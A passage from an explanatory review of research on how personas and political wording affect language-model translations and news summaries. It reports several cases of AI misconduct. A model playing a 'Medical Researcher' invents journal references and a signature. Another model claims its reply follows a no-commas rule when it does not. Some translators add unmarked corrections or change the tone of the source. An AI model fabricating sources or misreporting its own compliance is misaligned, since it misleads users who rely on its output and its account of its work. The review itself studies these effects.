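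Personas hardly changed non-fabrication scores. The largest drop was 0.12 points on the five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 improved a little. Personas do seem to increase fabrication, since answers with a persona won only 22 to 36 percent of direct comparisons on this criterion. Those answers were also longer, which leaves more room for invented details. When the researchers adjusted for length in the Qwen models, the average difference disappeared. A persona could still lead to serious fabrication in individual cases. Without a persona, one model refused to write a medical case study that referred to images that did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and later in the conversation it added unsupported journal references and a signature from a chief of orthotic engineering.

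Adjusting for length left the persona's estimated effect on rule-breaking almost unchanged, so length doesn't explain the broken rules in the same way. Compliance fell most for rules that govern the body of the answer, such as required words, banned words and length limits. It fell less for rules about titles and section labels.

The exact size of the drop should be treated with caution. The models obeyed every rule between 75 and 89 percent of the time without a persona, but with one they all scored between 52 and 60 percent, from a 4-billion-parameter model to the best commercial ones. Models that differ this much in ability don't usually score so close together. Something in the persona prompts may have made certain rules hard for any model to follow, and another team would need to repeat the experiment with its own prompts to find out.

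### The analyst and the regular expression

In one case from the study, a user wanted a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that would find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary, a yearly bonus, in German documents. The request came with a rule that the response must contain no commas.

The user had instructed the model not to use commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern, which contained no commas, so the answer passed. Given the role of "analyst", the model announced what it was about to provide "as an analyst", gave the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on how to use it. In the note, it wrote that the pattern was free of commas, as instructed. The full answer contained four commas, so it failed.

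The user had not asked for the pattern alone, so including an explanation broke no rule. It might even have been useful, because the bare pattern misses *13. Monatsgehalt*, which is how a German would normally write the phrase, and a user who received only the pattern might not notice. The problem was that the role made the model inclined to explain things, and the model applied the user's rule to the pattern but not to the prose around it.

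The instruction "Output only the translation" can fail in the same way. Like the ban on commas, it covers the whole response, so a single extra sentence breaks it. A role gives the model reasons to add one, since analysts explain, customer-service agents greet people and offer further help, and pirates say "Arr". Tan and colleagues may have expected this, because their prompt with personality labels ends by telling the model to output only the translated text, while their plain prompt does not.

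The harm depends on how the text is used. A person reading a chat window will skip a cheerful introduction, but software that pastes the model's reply straight into a lease will include it, and the tenant will see a bank chatbot's greeting above clause 4. The greeting is a persona leak even if every word of the translated clause is right. Ji and colleagues did not test translation or this instruction, so their 17 to 30 points can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

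### Does a good role prompt improve the work?

People who use role prompts can fairly argue that the benefits may outweigh a few extra commas. The expert role made Chinese editorials read better, and most of the models gave deeper answers in a role.

For open-ended questions that is often right. In one pair of prompts, a user asked how to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, with code. Without a role, the model gave a generic answer. When the user added "as a data scientist", the model chose methods suited to rare events and warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard sepsis treatment, can be dangerous for someone with a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

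In a translation, the same warning would be a serious error. A translator who adds a medical caution to a hospital leaflet, however sound, makes the hospital appear to say something it didn't. Ji and colleagues gave credit for going beyond a generic explanation, but translators and transcribers mostly aren't allowed to go beyond the source. The main benefit they found is therefore largely lost in translation and transcription, while the increase in broken rules may remain. Summaries fall somewhere in between. A cardiologist would know which result in a clinical trial matters most and could choose better what to keep, as long as the summary added nothing to the trial.

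Roles also don't reliably help on other tasks with a right answer. Ji and colleagues review several studies of this. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that personas had small and hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that expert personas helped with some tasks but hurt performance when the model had to retrieve knowledge, and they built a system that handles such requests without the persona.

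*Principled Personas* tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no clear difference. Irrelevant attributes, such as names and colours, often lowered performance, in the worst cases by almost 30 percentage points. The second result is more worrying for a company with a chatbot, because the chatbot's persona is much more often a name, a mood and a way of talking than an expert translator, and those traits are irrelevant to a document such as a lease. The translation experiments don't cover this situation, because their roles and tones all suited the text. A persona with an opinion about the text, such as a political one, is a separate case.

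Someone who only wants a better translation may not need to give the model a role. In the experiment with *El País*, describing the editorial's context raised the score to 8.30, and telling the model that it was an expert raised it to 8.35, a difference well within chance. Merx and colleagues broke their instructions into parts and found that most of the benefit came from describing the situation, for example that two friends were talking, rather than from instructions about tone. When their two largest Gemma models wrote the description themselves from the surrounding paragraph, they achieved 71 to 80 percent of the improvement in purpose that the prepared instructions had brought. A human translator would want the same information, and a client can check whether it is true, whereas it is harder to say what would make "You are an expert" true of a language model.

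## Political wording and political instructions in translation

The personas in those experiments had jobs, names and moods, but almost none had political opinions. A political opinion could damage a translation more than those traits, because politics often has competing terms for the same thing. A writer can call the same man a terrorist or a militant, and the same territory the West Bank or Judea and Samaria.

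### Political personas on questionnaires

Researchers have mostly studied political personas with questionnaires. A common one, the Political Compass Test, asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and plots the answers on a chart with two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Bernardelle and colleagues gave it to seven open-weight models. Each model answered as 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism. The researchers added no political labels at this stage, but the models' answers still varied widely with the persona. They covered 14 to 35 percent of the chart in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 37 to 49 percent in models with 70 billion or more.

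The researchers then labelled every character "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian". The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, moved 5.2 points to the right and 6.9 points towards authoritarianism, on scales from −10 to 10. The left-libertarian label worked less well. It made three of the four smaller models more right-wing on economics, and Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. Perhaps these models associated "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do. The label in a prompt doesn't reliably predict which way a small model will move. The right-authoritarian label tended to move the larger models more, but Bernardelle and colleagues warn against treating this as a general law.

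Personas also shift the political answers of commercial models. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They replaced each model's default system prompt with one of twelve descriptions, each 70 to 250 words long, of what the model believed. These personas ranged from moderate to hardline, and a control condition used none. Each model answered 70 statements ten times under each condition. The persona accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent of the variation in social values scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent.

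Those percentages are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum, as they acknowledge. In an earlier audit that they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The low figure for the choice of model in the newer study is more informative, because it would have been higher if some of the seven models had given the same answers under every persona.

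Bućan and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models are easier to push to the right. Most models start left of centre, so a right-wing persona can move them further than a left-wing persona does and still leave them no closer to its extreme. Similarly, if a model's ordinary translations lean left, a right-wing persona might seem to leak more than a left-wing one only because the translations started further from the right-wing extreme.

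In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) put 200 yes-or-no questions to a range of models and found system prompts largely ineffective, whether the prompt simply named a side or listed positions on nine topics. This seems to contradict the findings above, but most of the models tested were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts hardly shifted GPT-4.1's answers, but they did shift those of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and one small model, Gemma2:2b. Every question also came after four non-political sample questions with randomly chosen answers, which may have weakened the instruction's effect.

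Bianchi and colleagues had more success when they changed the user's message, without adding a persona. They replaced the neutral sample questions with political ones already answered from the left or the right, and the models' own answers shifted. When they reversed the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in the wrong direction, though the GPT-5 models and Gemma2:2b were again exceptions. A model that had picked up an outlook from the samples would not shift in the wrong direction, so the format of the questions probably explains part of the effect. For recent commercial models, then, the two studies mostly agree that a system prompt can change political answers.

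A persona's effect can also depend on the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares questionnaire answers in English, Spanish and French, with and without five political identities from Argentina, such as *peronista* and *libertario*. Without a persona, Qwen-2.5 showed no clear difference between languages, but differences appeared under four of the five personas. Mistral Large showed clear differences between languages only when it had no persona. A translation service therefore can't assume that a persona's effect measured in one language will be the same in another.

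### From opinions to translations

None of these researchers asked a model to translate anything. The direct test would compare ordinary translations of the same texts made with and without a political persona in the system prompt. No published study appears to have done this.

Questionnaire results can't replace a test of translation, because a questionnaire measures opinions and a persona instruction specifies whose opinions to give. A model playing Rosa should answer no, as instructed, when asked whether the government should have passed the law, but it should still translate *aprobó* as "passed". A model could give completely different political answers under each persona and still translate faithfully under all of them. Bućan and colleagues point out that their questionnaire can't detect side effects outside the scales it measures, and a persona leak in a translation would be one.

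Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, openly asked models for translations that followed a particular ideology, such as a feminist translation of a German short story. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 such requests in 2023, and GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025. GPT-4o sometimes added a disclaimer, for example calling a fascist version a stylistic interpretation and not an endorsement. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused requests for anti-Communist Party, pro-NATO and progressive translations, among others.

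These translations are requested adaptations, so they can't be leaks. They suggest that ChatGPT's safety training had become less effective at preventing slanted translation, at least when the user asks for it. However, Sharkey recorded only whether each model complied, not how much its wording changed. A model might accept a request for a conservative translation and then produce much the same text as before.

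*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the direct test. This benchmark covers six languages and presents situations in which different ethical approaches to translation conflict. The models mostly defaulted to representing the source faithfully, and they varied in how well they could follow a different approach when told to. This gives some reason to expect political personas to have little effect on translations. If an explicit instruction about how to translate doesn't always change a model's behaviour, a persona that never mentions translation may change it less.

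But a persona could also affect a translation less visibly than an instruction does. Sharkey found a small example of how this might happen in DeepL, a dedicated translation program. When Sharkey changed the name of a girl in a German story from Monika to Max, and changed the gendered words to match, the English translation used "mum" and "dad" throughout instead of "mother" and "father". Changing Max to Theodore brought "mother" and "father" back, so the informality of the name seems to have caused the difference. The name was part of the source text, unlike a persona instruction, but a persona with a page of political convictions could similarly affect the choice between "militant" and "terrorist".

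Even a careful direct test could confuse the effect of political opinions with the effect of having any persona at all. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), another questionnaire study, therefore includes both a centrist persona and a control with no persona, to test whether telling a model to be a centrist has the same effect as telling it nothing. The users' politics could also affect the results, so *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies what users disclose about themselves separately from the persona in the system prompt. A user who mentions voting conservative and then pastes in a speech for translation has not given the model a persona, but might still get a different translation.

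### One charged word in a recipe request

One political word in a request can change how a model handles a text unrelated to politics. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. "Neighbour" was the neutral control. They wrote the requests in 17 languages, but the recipes were always in English. A request in Ukrainian might, for example, ask for a borscht recipe in the language of the aggressor. Some recipes were for a national dish and came with a sentence about its origin, while others were for plain pancakes.

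Each model received each of the 196 combinations of language, recipe and framing word ten times, which gave 15,680 responses in total. GPT-4o sorted the responses by whether the model had translated the recipe, changed only its style, left it unchanged, asked which language the user meant, refused, or returned nothing.

The models often guessed which language the user wanted. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight produced translations into Russian. All eight also produced Arabic for Hebrew requests, Spanish for Portuguese and Lao for Thai. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the fewest different pairings of request and output language, with 11. GPT-5 produced 25, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and the four Chinese models each produced between 35 and 42. GPT-5 and Claude asked most often which language the user meant.

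The framing word affected these guesses. Mistral Large translated some Spanish and Portuguese requests into Russian when the word was "aggressor", and almost stopped translating when it was "coloniser". The models' choices were most similar for "neighbour" and least similar for "coloniser". Some models explained their choice by referring to a war or an occupation. Gorovaia and colleagues write in their summary that the Chinese models resolved conflicts silently, but their results fit this description only for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Kimi K3, DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choices most.

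Russian was the most common foreign language for almost every model and every framing word, including "neighbour", so the choice of Russian doesn't by itself show that the models regard Russia as the aggressor. Four of the request languages come from countries that were once part of the Soviet Union, and Russia borders three of those countries. A model that simply picked a large nearby language would often choose Russian too.

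The experiment shows that models respond to one political word, but it doesn't show a persona leak, because no model had a persona and the framing word was part of the task. That word was the only clue to which language the user wanted. A Ukrainian who asks for a recipe in the aggressor's language in 2026 very probably means Russian, so a model that answers in Russian has interpreted the request sensibly. A test for leaks has to keep the request the same, but changing "aggressor" to "neighbour" changes it.

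Gorovaia and colleagues also recorded only the output language and did not check whether the recipe was accurate. A small change would make their design a better test for leaks. The researchers could name the language in every request, ask for a translation "into Russian, the language of the aggressor" in half of them, and check whether the translated recipe changed. If the dish became "Ukrainian borscht" only in that half, the result would clearly show political wording affecting a neutral text, though it would still not show a persona doing so.

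The researchers note several limitations. The study was exploratory, and they report patterns without testing them for statistical significance. Software translated the requests, and native speakers did not check all the languages. GPT-4o may share habits with the models it judged. Many countries can share a language, so a translation into Spanish doesn't point to any particular government. Above all, the researchers warn against reading a political position into a model's choice of language, which might reflect only its training data. The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers set the models to vary as little as possible, and ten nearly identical answers provide little more evidence than one.

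### Political bias without a persona

There is more evidence of baseline bias in political translation. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compared how models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English, looking at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating into English and right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

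ChatGPT-4 more likely drifted towards the usual words of the language it was writing than followed one fixed political outlook, which should have made its translations lean the same way in both directions. Much English-language news uses "West Bank" where many Israelis say "Judea and Samaria", and a model trained on both would learn both usages. Human translators have the same problem, because the ordinary name for a place in one language may be a political statement in another. But the difference between the models shows that a language model doesn't have to drift this far.

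The language of the request may also matter, although the best-known example concerns political analysis rather than translation. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement by Ukrainian civil society groups, once in a conversation in Russian and once in a conversation in Ukrainian. Each time, Smirnov asked for a translation first, and the model wrote a political analysis afterwards. In the Russian analysis, the model called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". In the Ukrainian one, it called them a professionalised civic elite and compared them to watchdogs. Gorovaia and colleagues cite this as evidence that translation can favour one side, but the reported differences come from the analyses. Smirnov also ran only one conversation in each language, so chance could account for some of the contrast.

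*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) provides far more data on translation itself. Lerner and Yvon took 23,386 sentences from 2011 European Parliament speeches, each available in 21 languages, and had five models translate them in all 420 directions. They scored the results against the official versions with BLEU and COMET, the two automatic measures used in He's experiment. For each direction, they ranked the Parliament's eight political groupings from 0 (worst translated) to 7 (best translated). If a model translated every grouping equally well, each would average about 3.5. The table gives the averages for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B.

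| Political grouping | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left (NGL) | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens and regionalists (EFA) | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptics (EFD) | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members outside any group (NA) | 2.00 | 2.40 |

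All five models treated the large mainstream groups best and the radical left and unaffiliated members worst, or nearly so. The pattern is therefore not a simple preference for left or right. The result for the Greens is less certain, because they score about as well as expected by BLEU but very badly by COMET. COMET may have trouble with the subjects or vocabulary that Greens favour.

The points also don't show how small the differences are, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. In one model's translations into English, the average BLEU score was 39.8 for the radical left and 41.6 for the Socialists. A gap that size, repeated in hundreds of translation directions, is enough to put one group last almost every time, but an individual reader might never notice it.

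A translation can score low for reasons other than political slant. A speech about fishing quotas may be harder to translate than one about press freedom, and different parties talk about different things. Lerner and Yvon found that topic and party each had a separate effect. An awkward translation of a radical speech could make it sound milder, harsher or only clumsier, and neither measure can distinguish these. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, a 2026 follow-up, looks for a cause by comparing the translation scores with how well the underlying models predict each party's language.

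Lerner and Yvon gave most of the models only the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate. Gemma-3-4B responded with chatty introductions and several alternative translations, so the researchers told it that it was a professional translator and should produce only the translation. Its ranking of the parties was much like the other models'. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that the translator role removed the unevenness.

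Sharkey tested DeepL for political bias by translating pairs of similar German sentences about the left and the right. In one pair of translations, the freedom of the general public "takes precedence" over individual freedom, while individual freedom "is prioritised" over equality. In another, Democrats "are in favour of" social change and Republicans "advocate" stability. Sharkey argues that the English wording makes left-wing positions seem natural and right-wing ones seem imposed. Two pairs are very little evidence, and many readers would see no difference between being in favour of something and advocating it.

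The evidence of political limits on DeepSeek is easier to interpret. It translated a Taiwanese poem that ended with a call to embrace democracy, then replaced the translation with a standard refusal within seconds. It also translated an article that blamed NATO for the war in Ukraine but refused a comparable one that took NATO's side. Sharkey made ordinary translation requests, so the model, or the service around it, was responding to the politics of the source. Users can at least see a refusal, whereas they can't tell from a softened translation alone that anything was changed.

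The GDELT Project's *When machine translation begins to encode values* reports that language models sometimes change the tone of sensitive texts when translating them, so that a Kremlin statement comes out praising the Ukrainian government. They may also add a sentence of context or correction without marking it as their own. GDELT, which monitors news around the world, attributes these changes to safety training. If that is right, training a model to be truthful and inoffensive in conversation can lead it to add to or change what a speaker said, though an outsider can't separate this effect from biases learned earlier.

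### Two incidents with Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt behind Grok's replies on X without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

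This incident is good evidence that a political instruction can affect unrelated replies, because the company that controls the prompt identified the cause. It makes a political leak into translation more plausible, but it isn't an example of one, since the replies were conversation and had no source text to be faithful to. The instruction also concerned a topic rather than a character.

Grok also translates text on X, and some of its translations have been wrong. According to Israel Hayom's *X disables Hebrew translation, Grok confirms* (2025), X switched off automatic translation from Hebrew in November 2025. The explanation in Grok's replies to users was that translations had distorted idioms and context into inflammatory statements. Those replies are weak evidence of X's reasons, since a chatbot can produce a convincing explanation for a decision it has no information about.

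In January 2026 Grok translated a message from Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to the Maldives and added a reference to "anti-India campaigns" that Modi had not made. This was a serious mistranslation of a diplomatic message, but the added phrase doesn't show whether another political instruction, like the one in May, was responsible. The cause might have been baseline bias, since the Maldives had a prominent "India Out" campaign in the years before and text about the two countries often mentions hostility to India. The model might also have misread the original, which would be a plain error. Or something in Grok's prompt might have made it more likely to bring up political conflict, and only in that case would the prompt be at fault.

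Only someone with access to Grok's prompt could run the paired comparison that would show whether it was at fault.

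## News summaries with and without a party's viewpoint

A political persona can change a summary more than a translation, and researchers have measured political slant more directly in summaries. Some asked models for partisan summaries of real news and compared them with ordinary ones. Others tested how commercial products summarize partisan articles when nobody asks for a slant.

### Three summaries of each article

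For *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles on five disputed issues in US politics: abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) summarized each article three times: from a pro-Democratic viewpoint, from a pro-Republican viewpoint and with no viewpoint specified. All four models are now obsolete, so their scores don't apply to current products, but the method would work on any model.

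The partisan summaries contained the expected talking points. The pro-Democratic versions used words such as "strict" and "violence" more often when covering guns, and the pro-Republican versions used words such as "security" and "fence" more often when covering immigration. The researchers mainly wanted to know which of the two the default summaries resembled more.

To find out, they trained one classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell default summaries from pro-Republican ones. If two sets of summaries are very similar, a classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be about 0.5. If they are easy to tell apart, its accuracy will be close to 1. Vijay and colleagues write this accuracy as *diff* and subtract one from the other to get a Polarization Index:

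P = diff(Democrat, Neutral) − diff(Republican, Neutral)

Suppose the first classifier is right 58 percent of the time and the second 66 percent. Then P = 0.58 − 0.66 = −0.08, or −8 percentage points. The default summaries are harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones, so they are closer to the Democratic version. A positive index would mean they were closer to the Republican version. The table gives the results in percentage points.

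| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |
| Average | −4.86 | −2.46 | −3.95 | −0.04 |

Eighteen of the twenty scores are negative, a consistent lean towards the Democratic version. Vicuna's average is almost zero, probably because it largely ignored the instruction to take a side rather than because it was balanced. The lowest accuracies for any model on abortion were 52.3 and 53.3 percent, and these appear to be Vicuna's because the gap between them matches its score. At that level, its default summaries were almost impossible to tell from either partisan version. Even PaLM 2, which had the highest accuracies on abortion, reached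 only 67 and 69 percent. By this measure, asking for a partisan summary changed the text much less than one might expect.

The index has other limits. It measures only the difference between two accuracies, so 0.90 − 0.98 also gives −0.08, although the default summaries would then be far from both parties' versions. It also can't show the source of a lean. If the articles leaned left, a faithful summary would resemble the pro-Democratic version more, and Vijay and colleagues did not compare the slant of the summaries with that of the articles. The two partisan versions may also not be equally partisan. If a model exaggerates more when it writes for Republicans, its default summaries will look closer to the Democratic version.

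These results don't show a persona leak, because the researchers asked for the partisan summaries, and any lean in the default summaries is baseline bias, as in the translation studies. A fourth summary of each article could test for leaks, with a system prompt that gives the model a party's outlook and a user who asks for a plain summary. If that summary resembled the default, the persona would not have leaked. If it resembled the partisan version, the leak would be about as large as the effect of openly asking for a slant.

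### What AI browsers do to partisan news

Much newer models now summarize news for ordinary readers. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the summary features of three web browsers: Google Chrome, which uses Gemini; Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot; and Perplexity's Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and requested the standard summary. After removing failed attempts, very short articles and videos, the researchers had 13,777 articles with a summary from all three browsers, or 41,331 summaries.

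GPT-5.2 rated the articles and the summaries for ideological slant, attitude toward each party, anger and fear. For articles that had a given quality, the table shows how often the summary had less of it.

| Quality of the article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning slant | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning slant | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
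| Hostile to Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Anger | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| Fear | 27% | 20% | 17% |

The browsers rarely added a slant, giving neutral summaries to about 95 percent of ideologically neutral articles. They almost never added anger, but they added fear when summarizing 12 percent of the articles that had none. Xia and colleagues read a sample of these summaries and found that they had usually made a threat or criticism more direct by dropping the qualifications around it. One article opened with a fire that was under control and then explained how it had started. Its summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out.

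All three browsers toned down articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them. After reading 20 articles with their summaries, the researchers attributed this to how the articles were written rather than to bias against Republicans. Praise often depends on framing and choice of quotations, which are easily lost in a summary, whereas an attack on a politician is often the whole subject of an article. Attacks on Democrats were also more often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, which made the attacks easier to drop.

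This explanation fits Edge less well. It was the only browser to tone down right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" in 6.6 percent of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues couldn't see the browsers' system prompts, so they couldn't tell whether an instruction or the model's training produced this pattern.

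The percentages in the table probably overstate how much the browsers moderated the news. GPT-5.2's ratings of ideological slant agreed with a human's 80 percent of the time. Some articles it rated as slanted were therefore actually neutral, and a neutral rating for their summaries would look like moderation. Comparing totals avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 rated 61 percent of the articles as neutral, against 75 percent of Edge's summaries, 68 percent of Chrome's and 63 percent of Comet's. Edge clearly made the news more neutral overall, but Comet hardly changed it. GPT-5.2 rated 2,477 of the articles as right-leaning, and 2,469 of Comet's summaries.

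The ratings also depend on what counts as slant. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a text only quotes or paraphrases. A summary that begins "The article argues that" is a paraphrase, so it could count as neutral even if it repeated every opinion in the article.

The audit only partly agrees with the older experiment. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36 percent of right-leaning articles but only 16 percent of left-leaning ones, which fits a lean towards Democrats. On guns, where Vijay and colleagues had found the strongest Democratic lean, the browsers toned down left-leaning articles slightly more often than right-leaning ones (36 percent against 28 percent), although only 162 articles covered that topic. The two methods measure different things, but the newer results don't support assuming that every model's summaries lean the same way on every issue.

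### Telling a model that it is unbiased

Unlike the browser audit, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested a persona, one that was fair-minded and belonged to no party. The researchers assembled 742 articles about 181 news events, each covered by outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right. Thirteen open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then combined the articles on each event into one summary.

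The ordinary prompt described the model as a summarisation assistant. The persona prompt described it as an "unbiased summarisation assistant who presents information without favouring any particular viewpoint" and was otherwise identical. Research on political slant rarely includes a paired comparison like this, with and without a persona, on a task where the output should follow a source text.

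Huang and colleagues used five measures of fairness:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- the gap between the most and least represented political leanings
- how closely the mix of leanings matches the mix in the sources
- how many of the people, places and organisations in the sources the summary names
- how closely the summary's attitude to the main ones matches the attitude in the sources

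The persona usually made the tone more neutral and brought the mix of leanings closer to that of the sources. Its effect on the gap between leanings varied by model. Attitudes to people and organisations hardly changed with any of the prompts. With the persona, the summaries also named slightly fewer people, places and organisations. Nobody had asked for this, so if the drop is real, it is a small example of a persona leak. The researchers found that article order made no significant difference, but they report no significance test for the prompts.

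The paper's ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between each summary and its sources, need checking. The persona lowered these scores slightly, and the reported drop is exactly 0.014 for all five Llama and Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters, in all four article orders. Separate runs of different models would not normally produce the same drop in all twenty cases.

The direction of the lean also differs from what Vijay and colleagues found. When the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, a classifier rated 38 to 66 percent of the content of their summaries as right-leaning and 4 to 22 percent as centrist. Both teams rely on classifiers, and neither result is strong enough to settle which way models lean when they summarize.

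Another prompt gave the model each publisher's political leaning and told it to preserve the sentiment expressed in each article while using a neutral tone where possible, two goals that are hard to combine. This prompt produced the most neutral tone but also the largest drop in summary quality, and it did not make the summaries better at preserving the sources' attitudes.

### Should a summary keep the author's slant?

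Xia and colleagues mostly treat less slant as an improvement, although they warn that readers may lose something the journalist intended. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), by contrast, argue in *P3SUM* that a faithful summary preserves the author's perspective as well as the facts. They used a classifier to label 500 news articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. For each of the six systems they tested, including an early ChatGPT, more than half of the summaries received a different label from the original article.

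That figure is hard to interpret because the reference summaries in two standard collections also changed the label, in 57 and 61 percent of cases. Either those summaries are unfaithful too, or the classifier is unreliable on short texts. One of the paper's examples suggests the classifier is at fault. An older system summarized a centrist article about the problems facing the new president as "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change". The classifier labelled this summary right-leaning, though few readers would agree.

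Asking a model to preserve the author's stance did not reliably help. With that instruction, Vicuna's summaries matched the article's label more often on one collection (48 percent, up from 43) and less often on another (46 percent, down from 53). Liu and colleagues therefore built a system that refines a whole summary over many steps. At each step, a classifier compares the draft's leaning with the article's and adjusts the draft to bring them closer. The final summaries matched in about 55 percent of cases, more than any other system's on all three collections, though only slightly more on one. But the same classifier both steered and scored the summaries, so it is unclear how much of the gain a human reader would notice.

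Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) make a similar case for moral language in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*. In one of their examples, a news agency quoted campaign groups strongly condemning a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate, but it leaves out how strongly they condemned it, which the journalist had chosen to report.

One study compared a plain request for a summary with four prompts designed to keep the article's moral framing. For the most successful prompt, a classifier found morally charged words in the article, and the model was told to keep as many of them as it could. Eight media and communication experts scored these summaries at 3.96 out of 5 for preserving the framing, against 2.83 for the plain request. Crowd workers gave closer scores, 3.40 against 3.15. These human judgments are stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues'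 labels, although the experts scored summaries of only 24 articles.

Telling a model to preserve slant can also lead it to add some. When Liscio and colleagues had the model pick out the charged words itself, 23 percent of the experts' comments on its summaries were about moral language added to neutral passages, compared with 3 percent for the plain request. The researchers suggest offering readers both a version that keeps the framing and a neutral one.

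### One column, three summaries

Offering both versions makes sense because a single summary often can't meet both standards. Suppose a local newspaper prints a column that begins, "The council robbed tenants again on Tuesday. By seven votes to five it scrapped the rent cap, a gift to the developers who have waited years for it." A model could summarize this in at least three ways.

| Summary | What the reader gets |
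|---|---|
| "The council voted seven to five on Tuesday to end the rent cap." | The facts, but no sign that the column was an attack |
| "The council robbed tenants on Tuesday by scrapping the rent cap, a gift to developers." | The attack, in the summarizer's own voice |
| "A columnist accuses the council of robbing tenants to benefit developers by ending the rent cap." | The attack, and whose opinion it is |

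The first summary is neutral and the second keeps the author's slant. A summary in the summarizer's own voice can't do both, because it either states the accusation against the council as fact or omits it. The third summary avoids this choice by attributing the accusation to the columnist, which is usually the best approach for opinion pieces.

Attribution doesn't fully remove the conflict. The third summary still gives only one side of the argument. To balance it, the model would have to add the council's reasons for ending the cap, but these aren't in the column, so the summary would no longer be faithful to its source. Automatic measures may also misclassify attributed statements. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the sources mostly quoted the lawyer Rudy Giuliani, and 7 percent of the sentences about him counted as negative. In the summary, which included statements such as that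 he "criticises the judge's decision", the share rose to 50 percent. The classifier had apparently treated his criticism of other people as negative sentiment about him.

Slant is harder to handle when summarizing a news report than a column, because a summary can attribute a column's opinions to its author. A report's slant may lie in the order of the facts or in who is quoted last, and "The article argues that" would be false if the article never openly argues anything.

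### What each standard implies for a persona

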